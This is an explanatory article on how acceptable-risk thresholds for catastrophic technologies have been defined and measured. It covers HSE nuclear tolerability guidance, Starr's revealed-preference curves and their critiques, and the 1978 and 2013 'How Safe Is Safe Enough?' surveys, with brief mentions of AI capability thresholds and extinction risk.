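# How much risk of catastrophe people will accept from a technology

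## What it means to call a risk acceptable

An acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that a person or public body will accept for a stated benefit. Engineers, psychologists and regulators have worked on such thresholds since the late 1960s, mostly for technologies that do a great deal of good but could, in rare cases, kill a great many people. Much of the early argument was about nuclear power. Particle colliders, pathogen research and advanced AI have since raised a harder version of the problem, because the worst case people discuss for them is the death of everyone.

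In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the British planning inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. He recommended that the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on the "tolerable levels" of risk from such stations, and he wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation. HSE replied with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), in which it recalled how new this was. Many experts had thought the numbers too difficult for ordinary people, and others had said openly that most people only wished to believe there was no risk at all. HSE disagreed, arguing that experts could estimate the chance of an accident but that the people who had to bear that chance were entitled to a say in whether it was worth running.

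A power station would supply electricity for decades. Its neighbours would face a slightly higher chance of cancer, and the whole country would face a much smaller chance of a very large accident. How small do those chances have to be for the risk to be acceptable?

### A number alone is not a threshold

Calling a "one in a million" risk acceptable has a clear meaning only when we specify the harm, the period, who bears the risk, and the benefit in return.

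Official limits in aviation and nuclear power show how much the first two matter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation rule under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites a UK nuclear rule under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. The aviation number is 100,000 times smaller, but much of that difference comes from measuring risk per hour instead of per year. An aircraft that flew all 8,760 hours of a year at the aviation limit would have a risk of about nine in a million, roughly one-eleventh of the nuclear limit. The rules also cover different harms, since the aviation rule concerns the probable loss of an aircraft with everyone on board and the nuclear rule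 concerns the death of one person.

Risk figures for the same harm can be just as misleading when the period is left out. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) gives the example of a rule that allows someone who lives at a factory's boundary for 70 years a one-in-a-million chance of dying from one emission. Spread over the 70 years, that is about one in 70 million a year, or a seventh of the yearly chance of death by lightning that the Health and Safety Executive used for comparison (one in ten million). A newspaper could use the same words to describe a rule that allowed one in a million *per year*, which would be 70 times as lax.

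A risk figure's meaning depends on whom it covers, which the Health and Safety Executive illustrated with hang-gliding. A national average risk of one in twenty million of dying on a hang-glider is meaningless because nearly everyone included in the average never hang-glides. The relevant figure is the risk to people who do. This problem doesn't arise with a hazard that would kill every human being, because everyone is exposed, though the benefits can still go to only a few people.

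When people call a risk acceptable, they most often leave out the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive put a British woman's chance of dying as a result of having a child on the order of one in 10,000, and observed that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning this. Few people would accept the same chance of death from a neighbour's chemical store. Fischhoff argues that people choose between courses of action, each with its own risks and benefits, and that a risk is acceptable only as part of the course of action someone chose. He would rather drop the phrase "acceptable level of risk" altogether. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave his view some support when it surveyed the standards used by government and independent institutions and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases.

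Fischhoff also thinks a technology's benefits should outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across society, so it would approve a factory if the total were positive. But a middle-aged worker who moves next to the factory for cheap housing and a short commute has accepted the risk in return for something, while a child whose parents could not afford to leave when it opened faces the same risk without having made that bargain. Taken literally, Fischhoff's principle would let one person whose risks exceed their benefits block a technology, and he concedes that it needs compromises before anyone could apply it. Still, it recognizes the difference between the worker and the child, which a total leaves out. This problem gets worse as a technology's reach grows and more of the people at risk have no share in the decision.

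AI companies have mostly set a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the developer says an AI system requires extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as a proxy for risk that is easier to measure than the risk itself. A capability threshold doesn't include a probability of harm, so it doesn't show how much risk the company will accept.

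### Tolerating, accepting and believing

The Health and Safety Executive deliberately used Layfield's word, "tolerable", rather than "acceptable". To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to keep reducing it where practicable. To accept a risk is to take it "pretty well as it is". Tolerance is therefore conditional. If the operator grows careless or ignores a cheap new safeguard, the reason for tolerating the risk no longer holds, even if its probability has not changed. Later writers have not always kept this distinction. Koessler and colleagues, for example, list "tolerability limits" and "risk tolerances" as other names for limits on acceptable risk.

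It is more damaging to confuse the risk people will tolerate with the risk they think exists. Suppose one woman believes a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster and would tolerate 1 in 100. Her neighbour believes the chance is one in a million and would tolerate 1 in 10,000. Both support the plant, but their thresholds differ by a factor of 100. Researchers cannot infer either number from support or opposition alone. A survey that asks only how likely a catastrophe is measures perceived risk, so researchers have to ask about the threshold separately. What people would pay to reduce a risk is a third quantity, and it depends on their income.

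*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that people asked about both current and acceptable levels of risk tend to regard the current risk from most activities as too high. It also reports that people mean different things by "risk". Experts' judgments of risk closely follow estimates of yearly deaths. Laypeople can estimate yearly deaths tolerably well when asked, but their judgments of risk also depend on factors such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. So a member of the public and an engineer who disagree about how risky a reactor is may still agree about how many people it will kill in an average year.

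### One person's risk and everyone's

Individual risk is the probability, usually per year, that a hazard kills a given person. To calculate it for a plant, analysts estimate how often each important failure will happen, how much poison or radiation it would release, where the wind would carry the release and what it would do to a hypothetical person at a given spot, then add up the results. Societal risk is the probability of accidents that kill many people at once, together with the number killed. Regulators often draw it as an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

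A small risk to each person can mean a large expected death toll, because expected deaths equal the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's risk. A hazard with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone exposes each person to a one-in-a-million annual risk. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,200 deaths a year. If the same individual risk came from independent accidents, the expected toll would be the same, but the deaths would be spread across separate events instead of happening all at once.

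| Form of the hazard | Each person's yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | A typical year | Yearly chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single event that kills all 8.2 billion | 1 in a million | 8,200 | No deaths | 1 in a million |
| Independent accidents that kill 1,000 each | 1 in a million | 8,200 | About eight accidents | Practically nil |
| Independent accidents that kill one each | 1 in a million | 8,200 | Between 8,000 and 8,400 deaths | Practically nil |

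In the bottom row, the chance that all the separate accidents happen in the same year is a decimal point followed by some 49 billion zeros and then a one, so "practically nil" is an understatement. Yet someone who considers only their own chance of being killed has no reason to prefer one row to another, and neither does an official who considers only expected deaths. One possible reason for a preference is catastrophe aversion, which means treating a single accident that kills N people as worse than N accidents that kill one person each.

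Extinction needs to be treated separately from other catastrophes. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions appear in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, uses "existential risk" only for outcomes that would end in human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) kept this distinction in the assessment that the Act required.

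Measured by expected deaths, extinction is only slightly worse than near-extinction. A war that killed 99% of today's population would leave 82 million survivors, and a war that killed everyone would add only about 1% to the death toll. The philosopher Derek Parfit instead held, as Schubert (2018) recounts, that the step from near-extinction to extinction is a greater loss than the step from peace to near-extinction, because only extinction destroys the whole human future. He guessed that most people would disagree with him, and he appears to have been right. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, who thought that humanity should prevent extinction but did not rate it as uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. If a threshold for "catastrophe" doesn't specify which of the two it covers, some people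 will therefore consider the ambiguity trivial and others will consider it crucial.

### Once, or every year

Sources on catastrophic risk give probabilities per year, per decade, per century or per decision. If the yearly chance is constant and each year is independent of the last, a total risk *P* over *n* years corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). Dividing *P* by *n* is a good approximation when *P* is small. For a 10% risk over ten years, the formula gives 1.05% a year and division gives 1%, but for a 50% risk over the same period, the figures are 6.7% and 5%.

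Small yearly risks build up. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% over a decade and 63% over a century, and it passes 50% in the 69th year.

A one-off gamble is not directly comparable with a yearly risk. If a physics experiment runs once with a 1% chance of disaster, there is a 99% chance that the danger is then over for good. If an activity has a 1% chance of disaster each year, its total risk depends on how long it goes on, and by the eleventh year that total is higher than the risk of a single 10% gamble. The benefits usually differ too, since a power station provides them year by year, while a single gamble might win something permanent. With a yearly risk, society can also watch the near misses and then tighten the rules or shut the activity down, which is what the Health and Safety Executive had in mind when it made continued review part of tolerating a risk.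 Anyone taking a one-off gamble can reduce the risk only beforehand.

The assumption that years are independent can fail too. Suppose experts give a new machine a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years because they are unsure whether its design is sound. The machine will kill everyone on the first day if the design is unsound, and otherwise never will. The whole 10% risk then falls on the first day, so "about 1% a year" is too low for the first year and too high for every later year.

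Finally, the same yearly risk can look different to a person and to a society. The Health and Safety Executive reported that a British man of 60 had about a one-in-65 chance of dying within the year from all causes. Adding one percentage point would not double that chance, and he might well accept it in exchange for a cure for heart disease. A society has no comparable natural lifespan, and a 1% yearly risk of destruction means it will probably be destroyed within a century.

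### Where a threshold comes from

People have set thresholds for acceptable risk by comparing a technology's risk with risks that others already run, by asking people how much risk they would accept, and by calculating whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

Comparison relies on revealed preference, which infers what people accept from the risks and benefits they already live with. The engineer Chauncey Starr made the method famous in 1969, and *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes it as one of two ways to find out what a society prefers, the other being surveys. It has the advantage of being based on what people do. But it assumes that trial and error has already brought society to roughly the right balance of risk and benefit, whereas the respondents Slovic and colleagues describe thought most current risks were too high. Whether people choose a risk also matters. Solo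 rock climbing for five hours every weekend carries a yearly risk of death of about one in 100, according to the Health and Safety Executive, but a regulator can learn very little from this about the risk climbers would accept from a reactor. For human extinction, the method has almost no data, because there are no past cases to count.

Expressed preferences are what people say they will accept when asked. The main advantage of surveys here is that they can cover hazards that do not exist yet, but the answers may not mean much. Fischhoff argues that people need intensive interviewing to make an informed judgment about a trade-off between risk and benefit, so nobody can ask everyone about everything. He argues that surveys can at most provide general guidance on the trade-offs most people would accept if they understood them.

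The Health and Safety Executive sketched a calculation for nuclear power that would value each possible consequence of an accident, multiply it by its probability, add up the results and weigh the total against the benefit. It admitted that nobody had agreed on the conventions for valuing such things, and instead compared the chance of a given number of deaths with other familiar risks. For a single gamble that brings a gain *B* if it succeeds and a loss *H* if it fails, the break-even risk is a failure probability of *B*/(*B* + *H*). With a loss 99 times as large as the gain, it is 1%; with a loss a million times as large, it is about one in a million. The break-even risk therefore depends almost entirely on *H*, and for extinction *H* could cover only the 8.2 billion people now alive or, as Parfit would insist, also everyone who might have lived after them.

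## Starr's accident statistics and the first acceptable-risk numbers, 1969–1979

In his 1969 *Science* article *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out acceptable risk from accident records. Starr argued that a society balances a technology's benefits and harms by trial and error. People adopt the technology, find out whom it kills, and change it until they think the benefits justify the deaths. If that process is mostly complete for established technologies, their death rates show how much risk people will accept, and anyone planning a new technology can look them up.

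Otway and Cohen examined the article six years later and highlighted two assumptions that Starr had stated openly. The first was that national accident records were good enough to reveal consistent patterns of death. The second was that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to be useful for prediction. The second is harder to accept because, as Otway and Cohen pointed out, new technology was changing society quickly.

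### Deaths per hour, dollars per year

Starr measured risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure and benefit as dollars per person per year. For activities that people choose, such as hunting, skiing, smoking and private flying, he measured benefit by the amount people spent on them. For activities that people cannot easily avoid, he used the activity's contribution to their income. He then plotted risk against benefit and drew one curve for the voluntary activities and another for the involuntary ones.

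The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Driving is an odd inclusion, since people choose most of their car trips at least as freely as smokers choose to smoke. With so few points, moving driving to the voluntary curve would change the result considerably.

Starr drew three findings from his data, which he offered more as interesting points than as laws. For the same benefit, people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. In both categories, the accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

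Mining data also supported the cubic law, since the accident rate seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the hourly wage. Starr drew the disease yardstick from charts of how technologies had spread. As more Americans travelled by car, the risk of car travel fell and then levelled off slightly below the risk of death from disease. Nearly everyone travelled by car by then, so Starr thought this level probably represented a "true societal judgment" about risk and benefit.

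About one American in a hundred died each year in the 1960s, mostly of disease, a rate of roughly one in a million per hour. An hour in a car was therefore about as likely to kill someone as disease was in an average hour of life. Starr assumed that society had expected some long-range benefit from the Vietnam War, and calculated that the war's risk to society as a whole was not very different from the risk of disease. That average spreads soldiers' deaths over a population that mostly stayed at home, so it understates the risk to soldiers, just as a national average for hang-gliding would understate the risk to hang-gliders.

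The factor of 1,000 depends heavily on measuring risk per hour of exposure. Suppose someone spends 100 hours a year on a sport that is 1,000 times as dangerous per hour as a hazard that is present day and night. The person is exposed to the hazard for all 8,760 hours of the year, so the sport's yearly risk is only about 11 times as large. Both comparisons are correct, but a regulator who read "1,000 times" as a statement about yearly risk would overstate the difference by a factor of nearly 90.

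### From electric power to reactors

To place electric power on his plot, Starr estimated its benefit as the income Americans would lose without electricity. National income rose and fell with energy use, and he assumed that 35% of the energy consumed in the United States went into making electricity. From this he calculated a benefit of about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of the country's output per head.

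He estimated the risk by counting every death connected in any way with conventional electric power, and got four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. If such a station served a million people, each of them would face a risk of four in a million per year, or about one in 2.2 billion per hour. If voluntary risks can be 1,000 times as great, a pastime worth the same $1,000 a year could carry a risk of about one in 2.2 million per hour.

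Starr then compared this death rate with the risk from a nuclear power station. The public learned of his calculation largely through the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who attacked it in a *Washington Post* column in January 1970. According to Lederberg, Starr assumed that a catastrophic release of radiation would cause ten fatal cancers per million people. If a million people lived within reach of the radiation, a catastrophe every two and a half years would kill four people a year on average, the same number as a conventional station.

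Nobody would build a station likely to destroy itself after two and a half years, because it would need an expected life of at least 30 years to justify the investment. One catastrophe every 30 years would average a third of a death per year, a twelfth of the conventional figure. Starr concluded that protecting the investment might often require more safety than the public demanded.

Lederberg thought these were the wrong questions. He objected that the calculation ignored fetal injury and genetic mutation, and that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. If each catastrophe killed 500 people, the station would have to run 125 years between catastrophes to match the conventional death rate, far longer than the 30 years its owners needed. Public acceptability would then be the stricter limit, reversing Starr's conclusion.

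Starr replied within a week, in a letter from UCLA dated 16 January 1970. He said that Lederberg had missed the point of the article, which was meant to describe the balance society had struck in the past, not to advocate nuclear power or prescribe what society should value. He said he had called the analysis approximate and exploratory. He added that deaths were only one of the social costs, and that a fuller study would include disabilities and other harms.

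That is a fair account of what he had claimed, but it doesn't make the nuclear comparison any more reliable. If each station averaged one catastrophe every 30 years, a country with 100 stations would have one about every four months. The expected toll would be about 33 deaths a year, against 400 from the same number of conventional stations, so the nuclear stations would be far safer by Starr's measure. Even so, the country's citizens would be unlikely to accept them. The measure treats ten deaths at once the same as ten separate deaths, and it leaves out the evacuations and abandoned land that would come with each accident.

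### Otway and Cohen refit the curves

By 1975 other writers were quoting Starr's relationships without his caveats, and some seemed to treat them almost as laws of human behaviour. Otway and Cohen, working on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, tried to reproduce Starr's results from the same data.

Otway and Cohen started with the miners. Only part of a miner's wage compensates for danger, because someone in a perfectly safe job also gets paid. They subtracted the basic wage in bituminous coal mining, about $2.00 an hour in 1967, and treated only the rest as payment for risk. With that change, the cubic relationship became nearly a straight line.

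For example, if one miner earns $2.50 an hour and another earns $4.00, the second wage is 1.6 times the first, and the cube of 1.6 is about 4.1. Subtracting a basic rate of $2.00 leaves 50 cents and $2.00 as payment for the risk, a ratio of 4. If the better-paid miner has about four times as many accidents, the figures fit both a rule that risk rises with the cube of the wage and a rule that it rises in proportion to pay above the basic rate.

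The subtraction also has problems. Otway and Cohen cited handbooks on pay that attribute at most 10% of wages to job hazards. By that measure, at most 40 cents of the $4.00 wage could be for danger, yet their method counts $2.00. They also found that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, even though the small ones had higher accident rates, so something besides risk was affecting wages. They cited work by Connolly and Mazur, who had added other kinds of mining and more American states to Starr's comparison and found no justification for a cubic relationship or any other.

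Otway and Cohen then used a computer to fit power curves to Starr's plotted activities. For the voluntary ones, the best fit made risk proportional to benefit to the power 1.8. Among the involuntary ones, Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards and had placed their point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Without that point, the best fit to the remaining three was roughly a sixth power.

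| Relationship | Power of the benefit | Effect on accepted risk of doubling the benefit | Effect of ten times the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr, both kinds of activity | 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Otway and Cohen, voluntary | 1.8 | 3.5 times | 63 times |
| Otway and Cohen, involuntary | about 6 | about 64 times | about a million times |
| Otway and Cohen, mining pay above the basic wage | about 1 | about 2 times | about 10 times |

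A sixth-power law is no more believable than a cubic one. Otway and Cohen said that so few points did not really justify fitted curves, which they had used only as an impartial test of Starr's result. The fits also undermine the factor of 1,000, since two curves with different slopes are not a constant distance apart. With powers of 1.8 and 6, a gap of 1,000 at one level of benefit would disappear at about five times that benefit. Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter to people, but called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative.

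The dollar value of electricity caused even more trouble. Otway and Cohen noted that the American output of "electricity, gas and sanitary services" was $25 billion, or only about $100 a head even if all of it counted as electricity. They did not claim this figure was better than Starr's $1,000, but under a cubic law a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in risk. If electric power is on the involuntary curve at $1,000, it is exactly on the voluntary curve at $100. A reasonable disagreement over how to price electricity is thus enough to eliminate the difference between voluntary and involuntary risk for electric power.

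The evidence for the disease yardstick was also weak. Car travel had become more common as it became safer, but Americans had also become richer. While participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income after inflation grew about fourfold, so people may have bought cars because they could finally afford them. Otway and Cohen did not try to prove this explanation, and Starr had not claimed to have shown cause and effect. But when safety, income and car use all change together, a chart of them cannot show how far the risk had to fall before people would accept it.

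They concluded that the results were too sensitive to assumptions and to how the data were handled, and that simple mathematical relationships of this kind probably did not exist. That seems right for the cubic law and the figure of 1,000. It doesn't settle whether we can learn anything about acceptable risk from past behaviour, which depends less on Starr's arithmetic.

### Living with a risk and accepting it

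Accident records show only the risk people ran, which may be far below the most they would accept. Suppose a town would accept a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a dam failure, but engineers cheaply built a dam with a one-in-a-million chance. The records would show one in a million, 1,000 times lower than the town's threshold. So even when people accept a risk, its present level is only a lower bound on what they would accept.

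When people have no choice, it may not even be that. Lederberg said he gladly paid extra for safe electrical wiring and careful maintenance, and that what he spent was a measure of what safety was worth to him. He could not buy comparable protection from a nuclear accident, and was not sure where he could emigrate to escape the risk. Starr replied that household wiring was irrelevant to comparing nuclear and conventional stations, because people use electricity at home in the same way whichever supplies it. But he agreed that the argument was relevant to the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure.

 

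With an involuntary risk, the record reflects the decisions of whoever built, licensed or paid for the technology, and the people living nearby may have had no part in them. Starr recognized part of this problem, warning that authorities or dogma can influence the public's acceptance of involuntary risks. A power station's neighbours may be silent because they are content, trust the engineers or have given up complaining.

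People may also not know what risks they run. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein made this objection in "Weighing the Risks" (1979), a critique of revealed preference that extended Starr's comparison to 25 activities. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues had already found experimental evidence for it in "Judged Frequency of Lethal Events" (1978), which asked people to judge how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated some specific causes compared with others that were equally frequent.

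Errors of this kind affect any threshold taken from accident records. If someone believes that flying is ten times as dangerous as it is and flies anyway, the record understates the risk that person would take. If a smoker underestimates the danger of smoking, the record overstates the risk the smoker would take. Otway and Cohen observed that people respond to the risks they perceive, while statistics contain only the actual risks. Better information could therefore change people's decisions even if their values stayed the same.

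Benefits are also hard to price for reasons that are not specific to electricity. *Note on Starr's analysis*, a private note among Lederberg's papers, lists "thrill values" as something linked to the risk itself. A climber may enjoy a route partly because it is dangerous, in which case risk and benefit cannot be plotted on separate axes as if they were independent. The note also raises the question of where one activity ends and another begins, with cars and guns as examples. An average for driving combines a sober commuter with a drunk teenager, and neither of them has accepted the average risk. Otway and Cohen added that people often take risks for social reasons such as prestige, with little thought of physical danger.

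For catastrophes, the most serious difficulty is the lack of data. A type of reactor with a 3% chance of a major accident per reactor-year would still have about a 5% chance of running for 100 reactor-years without one. A clean record of that length therefore cannot rule out a risk of nearly 3% a year with much confidence, and a person deciding whether to live next to the reactor would want to know whether the risk was 3% or one in a million. Society has also had no chance to correct its mistakes by trial and error if the accident has never happened.

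### The case for watching what people do

Starr's approach still has a strong argument behind it, because people have to give something up to avoid a risk but not to object to it in an interview. A miner who turns down a dangerous job loses the wage, and someone who gives up driving has to find another way to work. A person who tells an interviewer that road deaths are far too high gives up nothing, and may not have considered what safer roads would require. If the same person votes against a lower speed limit, the vote is probably better evidence of the trade-off they will accept.

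Otway and Cohen granted this advantage at the start of their critique. They wanted to add more variables and some theory of behaviour to the method, and to use it alongside surveys. Economists have since improved on the mining comparison by comparing wages in more and less dangerous jobs while controlling for the jobs' other features. Such studies estimate how much extra pay workers require for a little extra risk. They still depend on workers knowing the risks and being able to change jobs, and they do not show at what point workers would refuse the risk altogether.

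Inferring acceptable risk from people's behaviour works best when they meet a danger often, understand it fairly well and can get away from it. A miner can find out how many men died in the pit last year and look for work elsewhere. Someone living downwind of a new kind of reactor has no such record and may be unable to move, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept.

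## Asking people how safe is safe enough, 1978–2016

Starr had inferred acceptable risk from accident records. In 1978 the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs asked people about it instead, in a study called "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, in Eugene, Oregon, and some of the members' husbands. The questionnaire covered 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, handguns, surgery and nuclear power.

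Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* with almost the same wording, so their account also shows what the original participants had to do. One group ranked the 30 items by benefit, gave the least beneficial a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as beneficial got 20. They had to count jobs, money and enjoyment but ignore any harm. For swimming, they had to consider the swimsuit trade but not people drowning. The other group scored the risk of dying in the same way and ignored the benefits.

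Everyone then decided whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as "good enough", meaning that more safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. Participants who thought a risk was too high wrote how many times safer the activity would have to be, and those who thought it needlessly low wrote how many times riskier it could be. The instructions described this task as "difficult, if not impossible", but compared it to voting on nuclear power or handguns, which people also do without all the facts.

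Finally, all the participants rated every item on seven-point scales for nine characteristics: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can avert it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

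### From an answer to an acceptable level

The researchers turned each answer about safety into a "risk adjustment factor", which was 10 for someone who wanted an activity to be ten times safer, 1 for someone who was satisfied, and one half for someone who would let it become twice as risky. They averaged the factors using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* factors, because extreme answers distort it less than an ordinary average. For these three people, the geometric mean is the cube root of 5, or about 1.7, while the ordinary average is about 3.8. Dividing an activity's average risk score by its average factor gives its acceptable level of risk.

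In the data Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013, nuclear power had a risk score of 64 and a factor of 2.5, which gives an acceptable risk score of about 25.5. The same people gave high-school and college football a risk score of 25. On average, then, they would have accepted nuclear power if it had seemed about as risky as football.

| Activity (2013, people who rated risks) | Risk score | Adjustment factor | Acceptable level |
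|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 0.7 | 44.5 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

Some rows don't divide exactly because of rounding. Some of the results are strange. The participants apparently wanted much larger safety improvements in cars than in reactors, and even larger ones in skiing, but were roughly content with handguns, which they considered the most dangerous item on the list. The skiing factor of 12.1 is hard to believe, because if two-thirds of the group had been satisfied with skiing, the other third would have had to ask for it to be nearly 1,800 times safer on average.

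An acceptable level of 25.5 is also not a probability, so a regulator could not write it into a reactor's licence. Requiring an accident rate 2.5 times lower than the present one would not work either, because participants wanted reactors to be 2.5 times safer than they *believed* them to be. Suppose someone thinks reactors kill 100 people a year and would accept 40. If reactors actually kill 10, they already meet this person's standard. Someone who knows the figure is 10 and would accept 4 gives the same answer to the questionnaire, but reactors are too dangerous by that person's standard.

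### Agreement and disagreement with Starr

In 1978, half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was about right, and 10% that it could be riskier. This was evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already balanced risks and benefits.

If society had found that balance, participants should have rated the riskier activities as more beneficial. Fischhoff and colleagues found little relationship between the two ratings. But when they used each activity's acceptable risk instead of its present risk, the correlation with benefit was 0.42 based on the safety answers of people who had rated risks, and 0.31 based on those of people who had rated benefits. The participants thus agreed with Starr that a larger benefit justifies a larger risk, but not that existing risks already followed this rule.

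Squaring these correlations shows that benefit accounted for about 18% and 10% of the variation in acceptable risk, far too little to support anything like a cubic law. With 30 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to pass the usual two-sided significance test, and the lower one doesn't reach that.

The answers gave less support to the large role Starr had assigned to voluntariness. Slovic and colleagues, reviewing the questionnaire studies a few years later, reported that familiarity, control, knowledge, catastrophic potential and how fairly risks and benefits were shared also seemed to affect what people would accept. These factors are hard to separate from voluntariness because they tend to vary with it. A skier chooses to ski, knows that skiers break bones, and can slow down, whereas someone living near a reactor may have no choice, little information and no control. Starr's two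 curves may therefore have separated activities by familiarity or control as much as by choice.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Because ratings on the nine scales overlapped so much, Fischhoff and colleagues applied factor analysis, a statistical method that summarizes many correlated measures with a few underlying ones. Two factors captured 80% of the variation. The first, which researchers later called "unknown risk", combined newness, poor knowledge, lack of choice, lack of control and delayed effects. The second, later called "dread risk", depended mostly on how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors.

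In 1978, catastrophic potential did not clearly belong to either the dread factor or the unfamiliarity factor. A scale's "loading" is its correlation with a factor, and the scale for killing many people at once had a loading of 0.62 on unfamiliarity and 0.55 on dread. Even the scale for dread itself loaded slightly more on unfamiliarity (0.67 against 0.60). *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) described a larger study that used 18 characteristics and separated the factors more clearly. Its dread factor included catastrophe, *global* catastrophe, threats to future generations, uncontrollable severity, involuntariness, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Newness and lack of knowledge stayed in the unfamiliarity factor, and the number of people exposed formed a third factor.

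The dread factor better predicted what people wanted done about a hazard. Slovic and colleagues reported that the higher a hazard scored on it, the more laypeople wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. But a technology could score high on dread because it might kill thousands at once, because people living nearby had no choice, or because other people got the benefits, so this finding doesn't show that catastrophic potential was the reason. Each of these causes would call for a different remedy. Later experiments isolated catastrophic potential by varying how many people died in a single accident.

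The factors also depend on which questions researchers ask. The nine scales used in 1978 didn't mention fairness or future generations, so neither could appear in the results. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which other researchers asked people how similar two hazards were. People judged nuclear and non-nuclear electric power to be quite similar, perhaps because both produce electricity, even though the two were far apart on the rating scales.

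### An ordinary year and a disastrous one

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, extended the work by comparing League members with students, members of a local group called the Active Club, and experts. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than any of the lay groups did.

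To test whether laypeople rated nuclear power as risky because they expected reactors to kill a great many people every year, the researchers asked them to estimate the number of deaths in an average year, and then to give a multiplier to apply if the next year were disastrous. People expected too few deaths from nuclear power in an average year to explain their risk ratings. But almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The researchers concluded that this potential for disaster explained much or all of the discrepancy for nuclear power. It explained less for most other items, where disasters played only a small part.

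For comparison, they used the US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. With 100 reactors running, the odds against an accident on that scale in a given year were put at about two million to one. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives an average of one death about every 600 years. Even an accident that killed 100,000 people would average only one death every 20 years if it were equally improbable, so expecting a much larger accident would not by itself make the average toll high. People who considered nuclear power the greatest risk on the list must have thought a disaster far more likely than the engineers did, given special weight to many deaths at once, or both.

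Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. These opponents did not feel the same dread of diagnostic X-rays, which also involve radiation. The psychologists suggested that nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons might explain the difference.

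The engineers' figures are not a reliable standard for judging the public's, either. The 3,300 deaths included only prompt deaths, not the later cancers that survey respondents may well have counted. A review committee concluded in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error, but could not tell by how much. The physicist John Holdren argued that a safety analysis of something as complex as a reactor was so likely to contain serious mistakes that the tiny probabilities it produced were meaningless. People who distrusted the odds of two million to one were therefore not necessarily being emotional.

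### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber ran the questionnaire in August 2013 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 83 people and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the remaining 75 people, 33 had rated risks and 42 had rated benefits. The task took about 90 minutes on average and paid $3, which may not have encouraged careful answers.

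| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76, from the League of Women Voters | 75, recruited online across the United States |
| Judgments that an activity should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
| Judgments that the risk was about right | 40% | 66.4% |
| Judgments that it could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |
| Correlation of perceived risk with adjustment factor (benefit raters, risk raters) | 0.75, 0.66 | 0.25, 0.19 |
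| Correlation of acceptable risk with benefit (benefit raters, risk raters) | 0.31, 0.42 | −0.12, −0.19 |
| Variation captured by unfamiliarity and dread | 59% and 21% | 47% and 37% |

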